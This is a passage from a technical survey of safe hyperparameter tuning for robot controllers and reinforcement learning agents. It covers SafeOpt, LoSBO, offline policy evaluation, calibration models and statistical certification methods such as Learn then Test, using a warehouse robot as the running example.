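The formula works when the complexity limit, a limit on the RKHS norm, is correct, although almost a third of the searches then make no progress. The bigger problem is that nobody knows the correct limit for a real machine. An engineer may know how heavy a robot is or how fast its motors respond, but Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to turn such knowledge into a limit. Choosing a very large number to be safe doesn't work either, because the search would stall and it's unclear what counts as large. Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO as an alternative.

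As with other safety constants, developers can't find a good β or B by trying several values on the machine, because values too low would lead to unsafe tests. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure SafeOpt is safe in practice while it depends on a complexity limit.

The kernel can cause violations too. Violations occurred even with the theoretical formula when the researchers gave the model a length scale four times too long. Wrong model constants have also caused safety violations on hardware, according to a study of an autonomous race car cited by Stenger and colleagues. Many researchers fix these constants before the search, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did, because estimating them from a few early tests can make the ranges too narrow. Fixing them requires knowing suitable values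 in advance.

A fixed β can still be useful. On average, about 96% of the searches with a β of 2 had no violation, and the first quadrotor search had none either. Stenger and colleagues accept the criticism of the guarantee but add that such rules of thumb may produce useful cautious behavior. That is probably enough for a small drone in a padded room. The worst function matters more than the average when a robot works among people, because the developers can't tell beforehand whether their robot resembles a function with no violations or the one with violations in more than a quarter of the searches.

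### Relying only on the slope

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, keeps the Gaussian process but doesn't use it to decide what is safe. After a test of x with the measured score y, another setting x′ enters the safe set if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The true score of x is at least y − E, and the score can't fall by more than L per unit, so x′ must reach the minimum. This reasoning involves no probabilities. If L and E are correct and the starting setting is safe, LoSBO never tests an unsafe setting.

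In the steering example, let E be 4. Gain 2 scored 78, so gain 4 must score at least 78 − 4 − 20 = 54 and is safe to test. Gain 4 scored 66, so gain 5 must score at least 52 and is also safe to test. Gain 6 still cannot be tested because the result for gain 5 only guarantees a score of 43. LoSBO reaches the same safe set as SafeOpt after each of the four tests, and the Gaussian process only determines the order of the tests.

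Developers can therefore adjust β and the kernel freely, even during the search. A bad choice may waste tests but can't make them unsafe. This helps reduce tuning harm because it separates the settings that must be right in advance from those that are safe to experiment with.

LoSBO had no violations in the experiments and the highest average final score. The lack of violations is limited evidence of safety on real machines, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the artificial functions themselves and added 10%, which nobody can do for an unknown machine. In the steering example, if the score could actually fall by 15 points per step, gain 5 might score only 47 even though LoSBO had classified it as safe.

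Whether LoSBO is safer in practice depends on whether engineers can estimate a maximum slope better than a complexity limit. They probably can, because the slope has a plain meaning: how much the result changes when a setting changes slightly. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from tests on the machine would be circular, because those tests already have to be safe. In their 2026 survey, Stenger and colleagues agree that simulation could help, but warn that finding a valid limit isn't trivial. Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the maximum slope, L, harder to specify than the kernel, so they removed L from their version.

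The other assumption is that the noise has a hard limit. Many sensors have occasional large errors, so E has to cover all of them. Fiedler and colleagues also recommend setting E to twice the largest error when false alarms have serious consequences. Otherwise the search may test a setting just above the safety threshold, and an unlucky measurement can make it look unsafe and trigger an emergency stop.

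LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though they saw none in their experiments. In 2024, Menn and colleagues applied the Lipschitz-based method to a car's steering control, and in 2025 Tokmak and colleagues worked on estimating the complexity limit instead of assuming it.

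### When one test is a whole training run

Stenger and colleagues describe controller tuning as a much simpler special case of reinforcement learning. Engineers have already designed the controller, so the search usually has to find fewer than ten numbers. Those numbers don't change during a test, and tens of tests can be enough.

Tuning a learning algorithm differs from tuning a controller because the search chooses a learning rate or a penalty weight, and the algorithm then changes the policy throughout the test. The tests also take much longer. The first quadrotor search took 150 seconds of flight, whereas thirty training runs of 10 million steps each, at ten steps a second, would take a robot almost a year. A run can be safe for days and then become unsafe because a high learning rate has made the policy unstable.

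The safety measure therefore has to reflect the worst part of the run. One suitable measure is

g(x) = d − (highest cost in any shift of the run with configuration x)

which is negative if the robot exceeds the limit d in even one shift. SafeOpt could use this measure without changing its formulas, but each of its assumptions becomes harder to satisfy.

The search needs a configuration whose whole training run is known to be safe. Engineers can usually find a slow but stable controller for a drone. But a new agent starts with an untrained network under every configuration, and its first hours may be the most dangerous. Developers would probably need a safe backup policy from the start, such as the one SOOPER uses.

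Similar configurations also have to produce similar results. Becktepe and colleagues found that, measured by reward, some configurations that nearly failed were right next to very good ones. If violations change as sharply, the Lipschitz constant L has to be large. In the steering example, an L of 30 would have kept the search at gain 1.

The random seed adds far more noise than a sensor does. In one case from *SB-TRPO*, the share of episodes without violations varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. If the required share is 90% and E is 50 points, even a perfect result guarantees only 50%, so LoSBO could not certify any new configuration from it. Averaging over several seeds reduces the noise but requires more training runs.

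Like grid search, SafeOpt needs a grid of settings, which Fiedler and colleagues consider impractical for more than about three parameters. A version of LoSBO called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by searching only near settings that have already passed a test. This makes the computation practical, but exploring ten hyperparameters in small, safe steps may still take many tests.

One possible change is to approve a training run in short segments. The model would predict safety for each combination of configuration and training time, and the robot would train for another hour only if the lower end of the predicted range for that hour was above the limit. Otherwise training would stop, or a backup policy would take over. Berkenkamp and colleagues raised the drone's speed in steps, and training time could be increased in a similar way. Training is less repeatable than flying a drone with fixed settings,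 however, because two runs with the same configuration can produce different policies. The model would therefore have to take into account the current policy's recent behavior as well as the configuration and training time.

Parts of such a system already exist. Researchers have tested searches that stop unpromising controller tests early, both in simulation and on hardware, though mainly to save time. For tuning reinforcement learning itself, Stenger and colleagues cite Che and colleagues' risk-averse search, which favors configurations with steady returns but doesn't prevent dangerous runs. Stenger and colleagues also mention searches on physical machines for controllers that use learned models, including one for a race car, but they don't list the race car search among the safe ones.

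Developers can still use SafeOpt or LoSBO to tune settings that they can change without retraining, such as the robot's top speed, the distance at which it brakes and the strength of its safety filter. With learning switched off, each test is one short drive, as it would be for an ordinary controller. These methods can't tune the learning rate or the penalty weight this way, because the effects of those settings appear only after the robot has trained with them.

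## Choosing hyperparameters from logged data

Safe Bayesian optimization still requires tests on the machine, and so far it suits controllers better than learning algorithms. Developers with records of past operation may be able to compare configurations without such tests. A warehouse might have months of logs from human drivers or an older control program, with the state, action, reward and next state at every step. Comparing configurations on these logs harms no one, but a poor choice is risky because it goes straight into use.

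In offline policy selection, developers train many policies from a log, pick one and deploy it with learning switched off, so that policy has to be good from the first day. They can instead use the log only to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and then let a new agent learn on the real machine. This agent can recover from a poor start, but it also explores, so developers have to predict how it will behave throughout its training.

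### Offline training, online tuning

Offline reinforcement learning is meant to avoid trial and error on the real machine, but researchers usually chose its hyperparameters by running each configuration's policy in the environment. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this defeats the purpose. Developers who train 256 policies from a log avoid exploration during training, but they can still cause harm when they test all of them on the warehouse floor.

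Paine and colleagues trained that many policies for each of their simulated tasks, using three algorithms and varying the network size, the learning rate and the length of training. They ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure how good it was. An episode with their simulated robot arm lasts 20 seconds, so the same tests would take 142 hours on a real arm. In the workflow they propose, developers use the logged data to rank all the policies and run only the best few. Testing the top five would take less than three hours.

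### Estimating a policy's value

The ranking relies on a critic, a neural network Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The estimated value of policy π is the critic's average over the starting states s₀ in the log:

V̂ = average of Q(s₀, π(s₀))

Many offline algorithms already train a critic, but they also use it to improve the policy. This favors actions whose values the critic overestimates. Off-policy evaluation avoids some of this bias by judging a finished policy separately. The version that Paine and colleagues tested, fitted Q evaluation (FQE), keeps the policy fixed and trains a new critic on the log. For each logged step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) toward

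r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Suppose a driver braked at a crossing and received no reward, and the new policy would accelerate from the next state. If the critic's estimate for accelerating there is 20 and γ is 0.95, the target for braking is 0.95 × 20 = 19. But if no driver in the log accelerated in that situation, the 20 is only an extrapolation by the network, and repeated updates spread its error to earlier states.

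Two of the three algorithms, behavioral cloning and CRR, keep the policy close to the logged behavior, while D4PG does not. The critics from training overestimated the value of nearly every policy, and they overestimated D4PG's policies the most. On the simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies appeared to be the best but were actually the worst.

FQE removed much of the overestimation. For behavioral cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between estimated and actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks, where 1 means an identical order. The best of the five policies that FQE ranked highest was often almost as good as the best policy overall. But FQE still ranked D4PG's policies badly on the humanoid tasks. Developers who plan to choose hyperparameters from logged data should therefore prefer algorithms whose policies stay close to the logged behavior.

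FQE also has its own hyperparameters. Paine and colleagues used the default values from an existing program and found that the length of FQE's training mattered little, but they call choosing the other values an open problem. Checking several values against real performance would require the online tests that FQE is meant to avoid.

### When the log contains enough

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is just as hard as estimating how good each one is, even though rough estimates may be enough to rank the policies correctly.

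The proof turns any method for choosing between policies into a method for evaluating one. Suppose a policy's value lies between 0 and 100. One can add a choice at the start of the task between a fixed reward of 50 and following the policy, then use the method to pick the better option. The next fixed reward is 75 if the method picks the policy and 25 if it doesn't. Seven rounds narrow the value to a range of less than 1. An efficient selection method would therefore also give an efficient evaluation method, and earlier work had shown that no evaluation method is efficient in every environment.

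In the worst case, the number of logged episodes needed grows at least in proportion to

A^(H−1) / ε²

apart from minor factors, where A is the number of actions, H is the number of decisions in an episode and ε is the acceptable loss. Ten more decisions multiply the requirement by 1,024 even with only two actions. The reason is that a reward may depend on one exact sequence of actions that the log hardly ever contains.

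Real tasks are usually easier than this. FQE can work with a reasonable amount of data if the log covers the situations and actions that every candidate policy would produce and the critic can represent their values.

Liu and colleagues also propose an alternative, IBES, which measures contradictions within a critic's estimates. If a critic values an action at 20, but the action brings a reward of 1 and leads to a state the critic values at 15, its two estimates of the action are 20 and 16, which differ by 4. IBES chooses the candidate with the smallest average squared contradiction, after allowing for chance in the environment. Developers can select IBES's own hyperparameters on a held-out part of the log, which is an advantage over FQE. However, the candidates must include a critic close to the ideal one. A critic whose values are all 100 times too large would still lead to perfect decisions,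 but IBES would reject it.

In two simple control tasks, using FQE to select ten candidates and IBES to choose among them worked consistently well. On logs from two Atari video games, neither FQE nor IBES consistently beat picking a policy at random. The Atari results probably differ from those of Paine and colleagues in large part because nobody had designed the Atari logs to cover what the candidates would do. A developer with a warehouse log can't easily tell which of these results to expect.

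### What offline tuning gives up

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) measured the loss from tuning offline. Its algorithm, RAMBO, learns a model of the environment from the log and trains a policy in that model. It also repeatedly adjusts the model to make the policy do worse, while keeping it consistent with the logged steps. The model therefore becomes pessimistic mainly about actions that the log doesn't cover.

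They compared three configurations, which differed in the length of the imagined episodes, k, and the strength of the pessimism, λ. For the online version, they ran the policies from each configuration in the simulated environment and reported the best. For the offline version, they chose the configuration with the lowest value of

average Q at the end of training + variance of that average over the last 100 iterations

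This rule ranks low estimates above high ones, the reverse of ranking by estimated value. It flags critics whose values have grown out of control. The table shows three of the 18 datasets, with the rule's result in parentheses. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

| Dataset | k = 2, λ = 0.0003 | k = 5, λ = 0.0003 | k = 5, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, mixed-quality log | 6.7 (23 million) | 62.1 (4.3 million) | 85.0 (259) |
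| Running robot, log with expert data | 78.1 (987) | 93.7 (1,009) | 92.9 (1,013) |
| Four-legged robot in a medium-sized maze | 3.8 (−72.4) | 1.6 (−72.2) | 23.2 (−71.2) |

For the walker, the rule clearly identified the two bad configurations. In the maze, it gave nearly the same result for all three configurations and selected a poor one. Over the 12 datasets with running and hopping robots, the total score was 826.2 with online tuning and 785.5 with offline tuning, a loss of about 5%. Over the six maze datasets, the total fell from 67.0 to 37.8, a loss of 44%.

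The online figure is the best of three results from the same runs, so luck may have inflated it, while the offline figure comes from five new runs per dataset. But the offline version also benefited from some online testing, because Rigter and colleagues kept a different way of generating imagined episodes for most of the mazes after it had performed better. The comparison also covers only three configurations, so it doesn't measure how much a large search would lose.

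### Putting a number on the online tests

Most papers on offline learning still don't report how many online tests their tuning involved. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, propose treating these tests as a budget. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so that researchers can't quietly choose a new range for every task. Their procedure then simulates the tuning:

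1. Researchers train policies with randomly drawn configurations and record the returns of many episodes for each.
2. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of eight of these policies and sees the return of a single recorded episode.
3. After every episode, the researchers note the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
4. They repeat the simulation many times with different groups of policies.

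The resulting curve shows how good a policy one can expect after 5, 50 or 500 test episodes. Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well on all nine.

They also found that a few more tests can make the choice worse, because some policies had a lower average return than others but a higher maximum. Suppose a steady policy always scores 90, while five erratic ones each score 100 in a fifth of their episodes and 60 in the rest. Testing the steady policy and one erratic policy for one episode each gives the erratic one a 20% chance of looking better. Testing all six for one episode each raises the chance that an erratic policy looks best to 67%. In a warehouse, an erratic policy could be one that makes a robot take risks and work fast whenever they pay off.

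Estimating the harm from tuning first requires a count of test episodes, though the proposal doesn't include the violations in those episodes. The count also helps in judging the value of the tests. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with a budget of 160,000 online steps, testing every candidate typically produced better policies than relying on off-policy evaluation. At ten steps a second, that budget is about four and a half hours of driving, including time with the worst candidates in control.

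A developer could avoid many of these tests by training one policy with good default hyperparameters instead of selecting among several. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares offline algorithms on 114 datasets and derives default configurations that carry over from one dataset to another. Some caution is warranted, because with the cube robots, settings tuned on simulated data helped much less on real data.

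### Tuning with no online tests

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove the online tests altogether. Their algorithm SOReL learns several models of the environment from the same log and uses the differences between them as a measure of uncertainty. It works as follows:

1. It tries different hyperparameters for the models and keeps those with the lowest posterior information loss (PIL). For the usual type of model, this is the error of the models' average prediction plus the disagreement between the models.
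2. It also requires the error and the disagreement to be about equal. If the error is large but the models agree, they are confidently wrong.
3. For each configuration of the learning algorithm, it trains a policy in the models and predicts the return by taking the median over many simulated episodes.
4. It keeps the configuration with the highest prediction. The spread of the simulated returns indicates how far to trust it.

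In five simulated environments, the predictions were close to the actual returns, and their average error was less than a quarter of FQE's. A second method, TOReL, applies the same tuning to existing offline algorithms. It uses the predicted return only for ranking, because the predicted value is less reliable for these algorithms. TOReL did at least as well as selection by off-policy evaluation and was competitive with the online bandit of Jackson and colleagues, without using any online episodes.

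Fellows and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return the policy can lose compared with the best possible one:

loss ≤ 2R × √(1 − exp(−PIL / (1 − γ)))

where R is the largest possible loss and the PIL is the highest for any policy. With a γ of 0.99, a PIL of 0.003 already makes the right-hand side larger than R, so the limit excludes nothing. In practice the PIL is a guide for tuning and not a guarantee.

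The PIL that developers can calculate also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem averages the error over the states that a policy would visit in the real environment, while the calculation uses the states in the log. The difference can be large if the new policy drives where nobody drove before. The models should then disagree more, which would serve as a warning, but models trained on the same log can also be wrong in the same way. For the SOReL tests, the researchers deliberately collected logs of varied behavior, but a company's logs are seldom so varied.

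### Rehearsing the whole training run

None of these methods can choose a learning rate for an agent that will keep learning after deployment, because they evaluate a fixed policy and this agent's policy changes with every update. In *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues (2022) suggest simulating the entire training run in a calibration model, a model of the environment learned from the log. Developers train a new agent in the model under each configuration, then use the configuration with the highest average return during learning to train another new agent in the real environment.

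The calibration model only has to be accurate enough to show which configurations learn well, not to produce a good policy. Tuning robots in a simulator relies on the same assumption. But the agent may take thousands of steps in the calibration model, whereas developers typically use a learned model for only a hundred or so. Over thousands of steps, a neural network that predicts the next state tends to drift until the simulated robot is somewhere impossible, such as inside a shelf.

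Wang and colleagues avoid this by letting the simulated agent visit only states from the log:

1. The model picks a starting state from the log, and the agent chooses an action.
2. The model finds the three logged steps that have the same action and the most similar states.
3. It picks one of them at random, favoring the most similar, and gives the agent the reward and next state from that step.
4. The agent continues from there.

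The weight of each neighbor is 1 minus its share of the total distance. If the distances are 1, 2 and 5, the weights are 7/8, 6/8 and 3/8. They add up to 2, so the probabilities are about 44%, 38% and 19%.

The method depends on how it measures similarity between states. Two places on opposite sides of a shelf may be 1 meter apart on the map, but a robot may have to travel 40 meters between them. Wang and colleagues therefore train a neural network to give each state new coordinates, so that states that follow one another in the log are close together and most others are far apart. They use the network only to measure similarity, not to generate new states.

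When the agent chooses an action that nobody took in a similar situation, the model ends the episode and gives the agent the lowest return in the log. In ordinary offline learning, such pessimism keeps the final policy away from situations and actions that the data doesn't cover. Here it is meant to make the simulation realistic. If unknown actions earned high returns, the agent would keep repeating one of them, and the developers would tune the hyperparameters for a situation that doesn't exist.

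The method suits hyperparameters whose influence fades, such as the initial value of a learning rate that later adapts, because testing in the calibration model covers only early learning. Developers can also use any search method in the model, including ordinary Bayesian optimization, which is harmless there but would have made the quadrotor unstable.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove two results about calibration models in general. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most εₚ in total, and its rewards differ by at most εᵣ. Rewards lie between 0 and r. Theorem 1 states that for any agent that learns for T steps, the expected total reward in the model, V̂, and in reality, V, satisfy

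|V − V̂| ≤ εᵣT + εₚrT²/2

The square arises because a wrong transition can affect the rewards of all later steps. An error at the first step can spoil up to T − 1 rewards, an error at the second up to T − 2, and so on, which adds up to about T²/2.

Theorem 2 concerns the chosen configuration λ̃. With probability at least 1 − δ, its real performance falls short of the best configuration λ* by at most

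2εᵣT + εₚrT² + rT√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)

where n is the number of simulated runs per configuration. The first two terms are twice the error in Theorem 1, because the model may underrate the best configuration and overrate the chosen one.

These limits are too loose to use. If εₚ is 0.001, a perfect matching of model and reality would still go wrong at only about one step in 2,000. With a maximum reward of 1 and a run of 1,000 steps, however, the middle term in Theorem 2 is

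0.001 × 1 × 1,000² = 1,000

This equals the largest total reward the agent could earn, so the theorem holds even if the chosen configuration earns nothing and the best one earns the maximum. That run would take the warehouse robot 100 seconds. For a run of 10 million steps, the theorem would rule out nothing unless εₚ were below one in 10 million.

The same reasoning applies to a cost signal. Theorem 1 would allow an error of 500 violations in 1,000 steps, whereas the limit in Safety Gym was 25.

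The proof of Theorem 2 in the May 2022 text also contains a mistake. Its last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n runs is likely to be from the true average. The inequality applies to a configuration that one has fixed in advance. This is true of λ*, but λ̃ is the configuration with the highest simulated average, and it may have won partly by luck. The proof treats both in the same way. To repair it, one can require the inequality to hold for all |Λ| configurations at once, which changes the last term to

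rT√(2 ln(2|Λ|/δ)/n)

With 27 configurations, 30 runs each and a δ of 5%, the term rises from 54% to 68% of the largest possible reward. About 48 runs per configuration would bring it back to 54%. Simulated runs take only computing time, so the mistake is easy to correct and doesn't affect the method itself. The main obstacle is the T² term, which no number of simulated runs can reduce.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with long runs. They expect better guarantees if performance changes smoothly with the hyperparameters, because even an approximate model could then separate good regions from bad ones. But Becktepe and colleagues found near-failures right beside high scores, so performance doesn't always change smoothly.

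### Successes and a failure

The method works much better in some experiments than the theorems suggest. Wang and colleagues tested it on Acrobot, where an agent must swing up a two-part pendulum, and Puddle World, where it must reach a goal while avoiding puddles. They built each calibration model from a log of 5,000 steps taken by a nearly optimal policy, and repeated the procedure with 30 different logs.

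In both tasks, the nearest-neighbor model selected the same hyperparameters as a full search in the real environment would have. Neural network models often selected poor ones. A fixed policy trained on the same logs generally did worse than an agent that learned with randomly chosen hyperparameters. The logs were therefore sufficient for tuning even though they were too limited for learning a good policy.

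Shorter logs of 500 steps worked about as well, and so did logs from much worse policies. The chosen hyperparameters also still worked well when the researchers doubled the length and mass of the pendulum's first part after collecting the log. Fixed policies performed poorly after this change because they couldn't adapt.

The method failed on Cartpole, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced. A nearly optimal controller rarely drops the pole, so its log contained almost no failures. The pole never fell in the resulting model, so most configurations looked excellent. The log of a controller that failed twice as often still contained too few failures. The log of a random controller, which drops the pole every few steps, gave the best model of the three, but performance was still poor because that log contained no long periods of balancing.

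Logs from several earlier tasks could replace the model in some cases. *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits* (2025) uses past tasks to choose settings such as the strength of exploration, and calculates how many tasks a given accuracy requires. The calculation assumes the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones. The method also covers only bandit algorithms, whose choices don't change the situation they face next, so it is better suited to websites than to robots.

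### Careful operators leave few violations

Failures in Cartpole at least affected the reward. Rare accidents are harder to judge from a log, because rewards are logged constantly while careful operators may go months without a violation.

Suppose human drivers pass a blind corner 10,000 times and cut it at speed in ten of those cases. If cutting the corner carries a 5% risk of hitting somebody, the probability that the log contains no such collision is

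0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

All ten fast passes show how much time the shortcut saves. A new policy that always cut the corner would cause about 500 collisions in 10,000 passes, but six logs out of ten would make it look faster and no more dangerous. A log ten times as long would almost certainly reveal the risk, but a log of any length would miss it if the drivers never cut the corner.

Good operators also make dangerous actions look safe in the logs by correcting them. A log may show a sharp turn toward a person that avoided contact only because the operator then braked hard. Off-policy evaluation takes into account that the new policy might not brake, but to estimate the consequences it needs logged cases in which the operator didn't brake after such a turn.

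The nearest-neighbor calibration model cannot simulate violations if the log contains none, because every simulated step inside the known area comes from the log. An agent that takes random actions half the time would show zero violations, the same as one that takes them 1% of the time. The pessimistic default helps little, since the lowest return in a careful operator's log may come from a slow shift rather than an accident. Developers could instead count each unknown action as a violation. This would favor configurations that keep the agent close to the behavior in the log, but the agent would probably learn more slowly.

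Wang and colleagues suggest building several calibration models from different parts of the log and judging each configuration by its worst result across them. This protects against chance differences between the models, but not against an accident that appears nowhere in the log.

Near misses are more common than accidents. A log that records the distance to the nearest person at every step may contain hundreds of close passes even if nobody was hurt, and developers can compare how often each configuration produces them in the model. They still have to assume that configurations with more close passes also cause more collisions.

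The remaining option is to obtain data that include failures. Collecting such data by letting a robot drive at random around people would cause the harm that using logged data is meant to avoid. Crash tests with dummies can supply some of the data, as can logs from discarded training runs, which contain violations that have already happened. Developers often have no other reason to keep these logs.

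## Guaranteeing the chosen configuration after many were compared

Developers can compare configurations on the real machine, in a simulator or from logs. In each case they keep the one that looked best, and its results overstate its safety because they are usually due in part to luck.

Suppose the warehouse developers have trained 50 policies, one per configuration, and each has a 2% chance of a violation in any shift. They switch learning off and test each policy for 100 shifts. On average, a policy has violations in two shifts, but it has a 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance of having none, so six or seven policies will probably have clean records. The developers pick one of these and conclude that it is perfectly safe. This error is called selection bias, and it grows with the number of candidates.

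A formal pass-or-fail test has the same problem. A test that wrongly passes an unsafe policy only 5% of the time sounds strict, but if 50 unsafe policies each take it independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) calculate in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that even a 1% error rate per test leaves about a 39.5% chance of wrongly certifying at least one configuration when many are compared. Unlike the risk that accumulates over the training runs, this one falls on the people who later use the certified system.

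### Correcting for the number of candidates

Suppose the developers require violations in fewer than 1% of shifts. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of n shifts in a row without a violation would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A policy that completes 299 shifts without a violation therefore meets the requirement with 95% confidence, as long as it is the only one tested.

The simplest remedy for selection bias is to choose one policy by any method, then test only that policy on shifts that played no part in the choice. If it fails, the developers can't simply keep testing runners-up until one passes, because that would again give many policies a chance to pass by luck.

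They can also test all 50 policies and divide the permitted error among them (the Bonferroni correction), just as they can divide the permitted risk among training runs. Each policy then gets an error rate of 5%/50 = 0.1%. Because 0.99ⁿ first drops below 0.1% at n = 688, every policy needs 688 clean shifts.

Testing in a fixed order avoids this increase. Before seeing any test results, the developers rank the policies from most to least likely to pass. They test them in that order, each at the full 5% error level, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe policy can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many policies come after it.

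In a real environment, every test shift exposes people to the policy. Developers can limit this exposure by ending a test at the first violation, since the policy has already failed by that point. The table shows the most testing each plan can require for 50 candidates under this rule.

| Plan | Clean shifts needed per policy | Most test shifts in total | Most shifts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
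| Test only the winner, on fresh data | 299 | 299 | 1 |
| Test all 50 with a divided error rate | 688 | 34,400 | 50 |
| Test in a fixed order | 299 | 14,950 | 1 |

At three shifts a day, one robot would need about 100 days to complete 299 shifts and 31 years to complete 34,400. The first plan appears to need the least testing partly because the table excludes the testing used to choose the configuration.

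Good policies can fail these tests too. A policy with a violation in 0.1% of its shifts, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 74% chance of completing 299 clean shifts and a 50% chance of completing 688. When policies are tested in a fixed order, the chance that at least one fails grows with each policy tested. If the first ten are all this good, the chance that all ten pass the 299-shift test is about 5%, so developers should keep the sequence short. They can also decide in advance to tolerate one shift with a violation, but the test for a single policy then takes 473 shifts.

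### No solution found

Developers with suitable logs may be able to run the safety test without exposing anyone. High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the fresh-data remedy to logged episodes. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes a version that works as follows:

1. The developers split the log into a training part and a test part. The log must also identify the policy that produced each episode.
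2. Using only the training part, the algorithm searches for a single candidate. Among the policies that it predicts will pass the test, it picks the one with the best predicted performance.
3. Using the test part, it calculates a lower bound on the candidate's average performance, which holds with a chosen level of confidence.
4. If the bound reaches the level that the developers required, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

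The usual way to judge a new policy from such logs is importance sampling, which gives an episode more weight if the new policy is more likely than the old one to take the same actions. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten logged actions, the episode gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A few episodes can then dominate the average, and the lower bound becomes too loose for the policy to pass. The method therefore works best for short episodes and for policies similar to the old one. It also can't detect dangers that don't appear in the logs.

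Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues presented in 2019, extend this design to any constraints that users can state and measure. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that stating a limit directly, such as at most a 5% probability of causing harm, removes the need to find a penalty weight by trial and error. Developers may still have to tune the learning rate and other settings, but if they do so on the training part of a log, a bad choice only makes the algorithm more likely to return "No Solution Found".

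That answer is necessary because there may be too little data for any algorithm to show that a solution is safe. As *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out, an algorithm that always gave this answer would technically count as Seldonian, so researchers should also try to make the answer rarer. The method also does not assume that the existing system, to which developers usually return, is safe. If the warehouse's old control program has a violation in 3% of shifts, people still face that rate when developers return to it.

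Developers can repeat the procedure, using each accepted policy as the standard for the next. *TAME* (2026), a paper on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, shows that losses can accumulate this way when there are several objectives. If each new version is allowed violations in 0.2 percentage points more shifts than the last, ten versions can add 2 points. *TAME* also describes comparing every objective with a fixed starting point, and it keeps search data separate from certification data.

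### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned the corrections for multiple tests into a general method for choosing settings. It starts from a trained model and a list of candidate settings, such as the confidence a classifier needs before it reports an object in a photo. The user chooses the highest acceptable risk α, which is the average of some loss between 0 and 1, and the permitted chance of error δ. The method has four steps:

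1. For each setting, assume that its risk is above α.
2. Measure its average loss on data that the model has not trained on, and calculate a p-value. This is an upper limit on the probability of such a good result if the assumption were true.
3. Apply a correction for multiple tests, such as the Bonferroni correction or a fixed order, to find the settings for which the data contradict the assumption.
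4. Return all of these settings. If there are none, return nothing.

The guarantee is

P(every returned setting has a risk of at most α) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee holds for all the returned settings at once, so the user can pick the best-performing one, even by reusing the same data.

The choice of p-value makes a large difference. A simple formula that works for any loss between 0 and 1 is

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

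where n is the number of test cases and R̂ is their average loss, if that is below α. With an α of 1% and no violations at all, p only falls to 5% after 14,979 episodes. The exact calculation for events that either happen or don't needs 299. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tighter formula for general losses and the exact calculation where the loss is always 0 or 1.

One experiment used 4,000 photos to choose among 1,001 thresholds for labeling objects. At most 20% of the labels could be wrong on average, with a permitted 10% chance of exceeding that limit. Another experiment used 8,000 images to choose among about a million pairs of thresholds. The classifier could reject at most 5% of ordinary images as unfamiliar, and its answers for the rest could miss the true class at most 1% of the time. One version of the correction transferred the permitted error of each successful pair to its neighbors.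 The pairs it chose exceeded the limits in 10% of the trials, exactly the permitted share, so the correction was no stricter than necessary. The classifier also recognized more than 99% of images from a different collection as unfamiliar.

Testing a million candidates was practical because they all used the same recorded images, which don't change when a threshold does. But a robot's policy affects what happens next, so each candidate usually needs its own episodes, and exposure to risk grows with the number of candidates.

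A fixed order can limit this exposure if it runs from cautious to bold. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) starts with lists of recommendations short enough to be certain to meet the limit on irrelevant items, and lengthens them until the test fails. Warehouse developers could raise a robot's top speed in the same way, and would never try the speeds above the first failure. If they don't know which settings are most promising, they can use a compromise from *Learn then Test* and start at several points in the order, dividing the allowed chance of error among them. With five starting points, each policy needs 459 shifts without a violation to pass, and at most five shifts can have a violation.

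The guarantee covers only the risks that developers include, as with SafeOpt's protection of the drone. Farzaneh and Simeone show this with a simulated mobile network that had to keep average delays within limits for two classes of users. When Learn then Test controlled only the first class's delay, the chosen setting broke the second class's limit in 83% of repetitions. When it controlled only the second class's delay, the chosen setting broke the first class's limit in 87%.

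Pareto testing, described in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022), controls both. It uses one part of the data to find and rank the settings with the best trade-offs, then tests them in that order on the other part. In the same network example, it kept both delays under control.

### Stopping early

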